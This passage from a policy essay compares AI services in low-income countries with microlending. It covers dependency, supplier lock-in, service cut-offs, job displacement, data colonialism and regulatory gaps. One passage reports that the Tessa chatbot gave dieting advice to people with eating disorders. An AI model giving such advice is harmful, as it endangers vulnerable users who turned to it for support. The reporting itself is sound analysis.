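Critics generally acknowledge the shortage. In Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, the doctor Nicholas Okumu accepts that AI could help clinics close the gap in care, but asks whether its promoters are honest about how far there is to go. The Penda trial supports him, since clinicians' notes improved but patients' recovery did not clearly improve. EdTech Hub, a research group on technology in schools, goes further and wants teachers equipped to "resist AI neocolonialism".

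Donors can also leave. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, notes that Horizon1000 came about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency. The closure makes new money more welcome to health ministries, but it also shows how suddenly funding can stop. Refusing the programme would leave patients with the care they have now, which may be worse. A ministry could accept it and ask the partners to publish a plan for 2029, including a budget and who will pay, before the first clinics are fully equipped. It could also choose some clinics at random to join later, to measure whether rural Rwandan patients recover better under the programme, which the Nairobi trial can't show.

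### The five questions

1. **Is the person better off than if left out?** Pupils in Edo and Sierra Leone learned more on average, though those who started behind gained least. Patients at Penda may have gained a little. Among Kenyan business owners, stronger ones probably gained, and weaker ones did worse than similar owners who got a printed guide.

2. **Who takes most of the gain?** Pupils, and possibly patients, so far. Four cents a patient is a low price, and free Copilot accounts cost the Edo schools nothing. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google gain experience and possible future customers, which nobody has valued. In the business trial, no company appears to have earned much from owners who lost money.

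3. **What does leaving cost?** An owner can stop messaging the assistant at no cost. Pupils who use a chatbot for answers may do worse without it than if they had never had it. Penda could change models with some work. The cost for Rwandan clinics will depend on what they still have in place if the funding ends.

4. **Who can change the terms?** Penda decides what triggers an alert, while OpenAI controls the price and the model. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool fell outside its remit, which leaves ethics committees and data protection law as the main outside checks. Rwanda's government has most influence before the programme spreads. Patients and pupils have little say beyond refusing.

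5. **Who bears the cost of failure?** Patients do, with their health. Clinicians also remain fully responsible for their decisions, including the decision to follow a bad alert. Business owners who follow bad advice lose their own money. None of them owes the adviser anything, which is an important difference between a bad answer and a bad loan.

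## How far the evidence on lending carries over to AI

Most of the worst harm in the lending cases came from borrowers having to repay loans whether or not the loans had helped them. Cambodian families sold fields to keep up their payments, and Kenyans who defaulted on small mobile loans ended up on credit bureau lists. Harm from debt is a poor guide to AI, because someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot can stop using it. But some of the harm had other causes that could apply to AI services too, such as supply that stopped without warning and targets that rewarded staff for signing people up.

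### Obligation

An AI service that lends no money and takes no land as security can still affect how much people owe to somebody else. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI weather forecast for small farmers in Telangana, an Indian state that was part of Andhra Pradesh until 2014. Some farmers responded by spending up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560 each. A forecast that changes decisions this much is valuable when it is right, but a farmer who borrows to buy extra seed still owes the money if the rain doesn't come, and the forecaster loses nothing.

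Cambodian lenders kept borrowers' land titles as security. An AI provider may hold a clinic's records, a shopkeeper's customer list or years of conversations, which can similarly tie the customer to the provider. The tie is weaker because the provider can hand over a copy of a file and keep its own, whereas there is only one land title. Whether the customer gets a copy depends on the contract and on whether the provider has built a way to export the data.

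### Prices, open models and the cost of switching

More competition among microlenders often left borrowers worse off, because people took a loan from one company to repay another. Using two chatbots doesn't leave a person worse off than using one, so competition among chatbot providers mostly lowers prices, as economists expect.

Prices have fallen steeply. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. At those prices, the customer-service chat in the earlier language comparison would have cost 4.8 cents in English and about 60 cents in Odia, compared with half a cent and 2.5 cents on GPT-5 in November 2026. The real fall is somewhat smaller, because providers of newer models often also charge for the text a model generates while working out an answer. The World Bank adds that the cheap models are usually older versions, and the newest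 ones can still be expensive.

Open-weight models protect users in a way that has no equivalent in lending, because a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, whereas a bank can refuse to renew a loan. Local teams have adapted such models for their own regions, as with SEA-LION for South-East Asian languages and Latam-GPT in Latin America. A few have trained models from scratch, including Lelapa AI, which built InkubaLM for five African languages. According to the World Bank, regional models sometimes do better in local languages than the largest global ones.

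This protection may be getting weaker. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. A downloaded model also goes out of date, and running one for a whole country requires data centres full of chips that a few large economies control. The World Bank thinks full independence is unrealistic for most countries and suggests combining open models with computing centres that neighbouring countries share.

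Good evidence on the cost of switching AI suppliers is hard to find, but an example shows why lock-in can matter even when the price is low. Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic group, would pay about $16,000 a year for its model at the cost its trial reported. If moving to another model required $20,000 of testing and adjustment (an invented figure) and Penda planned two years ahead, its present supplier could charge up to $10,000 a year more than a rival before switching would save money. That would raise the bill by more than 60%, although it would still be a small sum for a group with 16 clinics. Lock-in of this kind would be a nuisance to Penda, but it could be serious for a health ministry that had built hundreds of services on one company's tools.

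### When the service stops

In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of the war in Ukraine. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and other services. According to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data despite having fully paid for its licences. It went to the Delhi High Court. Rediff (2025) reported that Microsoft restored the services before the hearing, two days after suspending them.

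Nayara says the court disposed of the case in its favour, but Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that the company withdrew it. Either way, the court did not rule on whether Microsoft had been entitled to act, and it left Nayara free to come back if the problem recurred.

Like rural borrowers in Indian states outside Andhra Pradesh in 2010, Nayara had paid what it owed and lost a service because of a dispute elsewhere. But the borrowers went without much of their credit for about two years, and they had nobody to sue, since a lender has no duty to renew a loan. Nayara owns about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global, so it could afford lawyers, and its troubles were a national concern. A village clinic that lost its software would be closer to the borrowers' position.

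The suspension covered email and office software, not AI. The best measurement of an AI cut-off comes from Italy, where the data protection regulator acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and OpenAI blocked access for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians began using tools that get round internet blocks. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people could have become very dependent on it, and programmers are better than most people at evading a block.

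Whole countries have also faced cut-offs. In October 2019 Adobe announced it would close every account in Venezuela to comply with a US order, but it reversed the decision within weeks, after the US government gave it a licence. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its models, and Chinese companies competed for those customers by offering free use.

The damage from losing a service seems to depend mainly on whether a substitute is ready. After the Andhra Pradesh collapse, microlenders were too slow to replace one another. A rival AI company can take on a customer who has been cut off much faster, so a cut-off by one company should usually do less harm than the credit freeze did. A government order covering every American provider would be much worse, especially for a country with no downloaded models to fall back on. It is hard to find cases of a school or clinic in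 a poor country losing an AI service because of a provider's decision, possibly because few such schools and clinics have relied on one for long.

Ordinary breakdowns may matter more day to day. The World Bank cites a study in Mali in which a more reliable app more than doubled community health workers' chances of completing the expected number of home visits.

### Human services that AI might replace

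The invented trader in the first section became poorer because the wholesaler who took phone orders shut down. The AI equivalent would be a clinic or an advice office that laid off its staff because a chatbot could answer questions.

In at least one clear case, though in a rich country, people who had relied on a human service lost both that service and the chatbot they were directed to. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, decided to close its telephone helpline and direct people to other resources, including a chatbot called Tessa. It took Tessa offline around the time the helpline was due to close, after the chatbot gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. The charity maintained that Tessa was never meant to replace the helpline.

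Examples of public services in poorer countries cutting staff because of AI are harder to find. The World Bank describes a more accidental gap in care in Thailand, where clinics tried a Google tool that checks photographs of the eye for a complication of diabetes. The tool rejected more than a fifth of the photographs because the lighting in the clinics was unlike that in its training images. Nurses then read those patients' notes and sent home the ones who seemed unlikely to have the complication, instead of referring them to specialists who were far away and hard to reach, so neither the tool nor a doctor assessed some patients' eyes.

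The evidence on jobs is better, but mixed. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. One large freelance platform reported that work outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, with the sharpest losses in jobs that AI can easily do. Other studies have found no effect on outsourcing, or an increase. A call-centre worker can lose a job to AI without ever having used it, much as Indian labourers could lose wages in 2012 without ever having had a microloan.

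Countries with very few doctors have little medical care to withdraw. The likelier danger there is that a health ministry with an AI adviser in every clinic trains fewer nurses over the next decade, and nobody notices because no clinic closes. As with microcredit, researchers would have to compare whole regions or countries to detect the effect.

### Counting the people reached

Microlenders in Andhra Pradesh and Cambodia often rewarded loan officers for lending more. AI companies have a weaker version of this incentive. A free user costs money to serve, so a company gains little by pushing the service on someone who doesn't want it. An exception is Kenya, where workers who scanned people's irises earned a fee for each person.

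Funders and governments have more reason to aim for scale. Horizon1000, for example, set its target as a number of clinics. Suppose one programme reaches 100,000 people and helps 10% of them, while another reaches 20,000 and helps 60%. The second helps 12,000 people and the first 10,000, but the first looks five times as successful in an annual report that counts people reached.

Even counts of AI users can mislead. Daniel Björkegren, one of the economists behind the Nigerian loan trial, pointed out in a 2026 article for the Center for Global Development that users in countries with low adoption are more likely to use Anthropic's Claude for programming. This is probably because the first users in poor countries are well-off people who live much as people in rich countries do. Björkegren wants AI companies to report how many of their users have cheap phones, write in local languages or live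 in rural areas. Companies already have this information, and publishing it would be an easy improvement. It would show who uses the tools, but not whether they benefit. There is little evidence on benefits, and the World Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

### Exclusion or extraction

Many development economists would say that worrying about bad terms is a luxury when so few people in poor countries use AI at all. By the World Bank's figures, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. *AI and the Global South* (Danish 2026) cites estimates that 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet and 23% in low-income ones. Together, these figures put ChatGPT use at nearly one person in four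 in high-income countries and roughly one in 600 in low-income ones. Usage has grown since then, but it isn't clear that the gap is closing. Björkegren notes that it seemed to narrow for ChatGPT between 2024 and 2025 but widened in more recent data from Microsoft.

On this view delay also harms people, but less visibly. Unlike a farmer who loses land to a lender, a patient whose illness goes unrecognised because the clinic has neither a doctor nor software appears in no complaint file. The tools can also be very cheap. In Ghana, pupils who used Rori, a maths tutor that works by text message on basic phones, gained nearly a year of learning in eight months for about $5 each, according to the World Bank. Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, studied teachers in Sierra Leone and found that AI answers were 87% cheaper than web pages because they used less data. Only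 2% of the web search results contained anything from Sierra Leone, and other teachers who did not know the source rated the AI answers as more helpful and more often correct. The World Bank advises adopting AI "with care but without delay".

Factors other than warnings about AI explain most of the gap in its use. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools lack regular electricity, 68% lack a consistent internet connection, and 89% of ten-year-olds can't read a simple text. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) argues that the effect of AI on poorer countries depends on which constraints hold them back. Delaying AI does a lot of harm where the constraint is expertise, as in a clinic with power and a phone signal but no doctor, but very little where the constraint is electricity.

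Other writers think the harm is built into the way companies supply AI, so wider access spreads it. In a 2019 book, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias used the term "data colonialism" to argue that companies treat human life as a free raw material, much as colonial powers treated land. In a 2020 article on the "algorithmic colonisation" of Africa, Abeba Birhane argued that imported systems crowd out local products and leave the continent dependent on Western software. The same year, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac traced colonial patterns in who does the low-paid labelling work, where companies try out risky systems and who writes the rules.

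The important claim here is about ownership, so better conduct by the companies would not answer it. If each use of a model makes its owner stronger, even a helpful chatbot widens the gap between the company and the country that uses it. Danish fears that poorer countries will be locked into supplying data and cheap labour while the profits go elsewhere. Some evidence supports this. In 2023, Kenyan workers who labelled data for leading AI models earned as little as $1.32 to $2.00 an hour, when the minimum wage was about $1.20, according to the World Bank.

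The comparison with colonialism has limits. A family that loses a field can't farm it, but a community whose recordings a company has copied still has them, though it loses control over their use and a share in the proceeds. Colonial subjects also couldn't opt out, as customers of an AI service can. Te Hiku Media's guardianship of Māori recordings suggests that extraction isn't inevitable. In *Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools*, Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino (2026) reverse Heeks's model to ask what "advantageous" incorporation would need. They study Commons Connect, a tool that a non-profit group based at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi built to help villagers plan ponds, wells and small dams. Young people from the villages run the planning with their neighbours, and the underlying software is open source. The tool was still in pilot projects when the researchers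 studied it, so it is too early to say how well the approach would work at scale.

Part of the disagreement is about what to compare. People who worry about exclusion compare a user with someone who has no AI, while those who worry about extraction compare the user with someone who has the same tool on fairer terms. Both groups can be right, because a teacher in Freetown can be much better off with a chatbot and still get a small share of the revenue it brings in.

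The rest depends on three facts that research could establish. The first is how much data from poorer countries is worth to AI companies, which the companies don't publish. If it is worth a few cents a person, a free assistant is close to a gift, but if it is worth as much as a subscription, the assistant is not. The second is whether open and local models stay close enough to the best ones for users to switch to them. At the moment they mostly do, which supports the optimists, but the falling share of open releases weakens their case. The third is whether alternatives such as teachers, local firms and books in small languages survive once AI is common, and the evidence on this is the weakest.

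### Lending protections and their AI counterparts

Some of the rules regulators have developed to protect borrowers have counterparts in AI policy. For the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), researchers in 135 countries looked for government laws, strategies and guidelines in force up to September 2025. The table matches four borrower protections with the closest topics the index measured.

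| Protection in lending | Nearest AI counterpart | All 135 countries | 39 African countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that the customer can repay | Assessing a system's likely effects | 49% | 18% |
| A route for complaints | A way to challenge harm and get a remedy | 43% | 33% |
| Conditions attached to funding | Rules for government purchases of AI | 26% | 10% |
| Plain terms for the customer | Public disclosure of the AI that government uses | 18% | 0% |

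Suitability rules in lending have only a loose match in AI regulation. A Kenyan app lender has to consider whether a particular customer can repay, while an impact assessment, which Peru's 2025 decree requires for AI used in employment, education and essential services, covers a system as a whole. The Kenyan business assistant would probably have passed an assessment based on averages, because its average effect was close to zero even though its weaker users lost money. Closer equivalents to the lending rules are hard to find. They would require an assistant to ask for a shopkeeper's profit margin before suggesting a price cut, or at least require its maker to report results for weaker users separately.

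Adams and colleagues do not measure whether a provider must state its price plainly. Transparency is the most common topic in the Index, with some framework in 58% of countries, but it concerns how systems work and reach decisions. For a free subscription, a plain statement would include the date charges start, the amount, what the company does with the chats and whether it can add adverts during the free period. General consumer law may already require some of this, and could be enforced without a new AI law.

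Kenya bans the use of a borrower's contact list to chase debts, a rule specific enough that a breach is easy to recognise. AI rules are usually broader. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law lets people ask for human intervention in a fully automated decision and contest the result. This would help someone refused a loan by an algorithm, but it does much less for a student who doesn't want a company to train AI on their private conversations.

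The Kyrgyz Republic's 2025 Digital Code lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court. Such a right does little for people who don't know about it, and nearly all the Cambodian borrowers who complained did not know about theirs.

Many of these frameworks are also weak. In the Global South, 78% of the cases that Adams and colleagues recorded are non-binding, compared with 42% in richer countries, and only 45% show any sign of implementation. In a foreword to the Index, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, blames a lack of bargaining power. Dhar argues that governments are trying to regulate technologies that they depend on and can't yet replace. If so, cheap substitutes and open models protect individual users and also make it safer for a government to refuse a technology.

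The World Bank advises governments with few regulators to start with voluntary industry standards and existing laws, while the Index by Adams and colleagues recommends binding rules where serious harm is foreseeable. In lending, client-protection certificates did not stop Cambodian lenders from making the disputed loans, which is some evidence against voluntary standards. But the binding Andhra Pradesh ordinance hurt labourers in other states. Binding rules for clinics, schools and welfare offices, with enough notice for providers to adapt, would avoid both problems. Someone would still have to enforce them, and only 28 countries in the Index had independent oversight bodies among their measures.

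Unlike borrowers, government buyers can settle the terms of leaving before they join. Australia's framework for AI in government calls for suppliers to pass on knowledge so that an agency doesn't become locked in. A ministry of health could also ask to own its records and instructions and to receive several months' notice before a service ends. A supplier gives up little by agreeing to these terms at the start, when it wants the contract.

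Funders' responsibility for harm has the weakest counterpart in AI. The Index doesn't measure it, and AI rules that impose it are hard to find. The International Finance Corporation (IFC) held that its social policy did not cover Cambodian borrowers' loan contracts. By the same reasoning, the policy probably wouldn't cover a farmer who lost a crop after following advice from an AI company that IFC had financed. Foundations and development banks could close this gap without waiting for a law. They could write into each grant that a tool's users count as people it might harm, and pay someone independent to hear their complaints.
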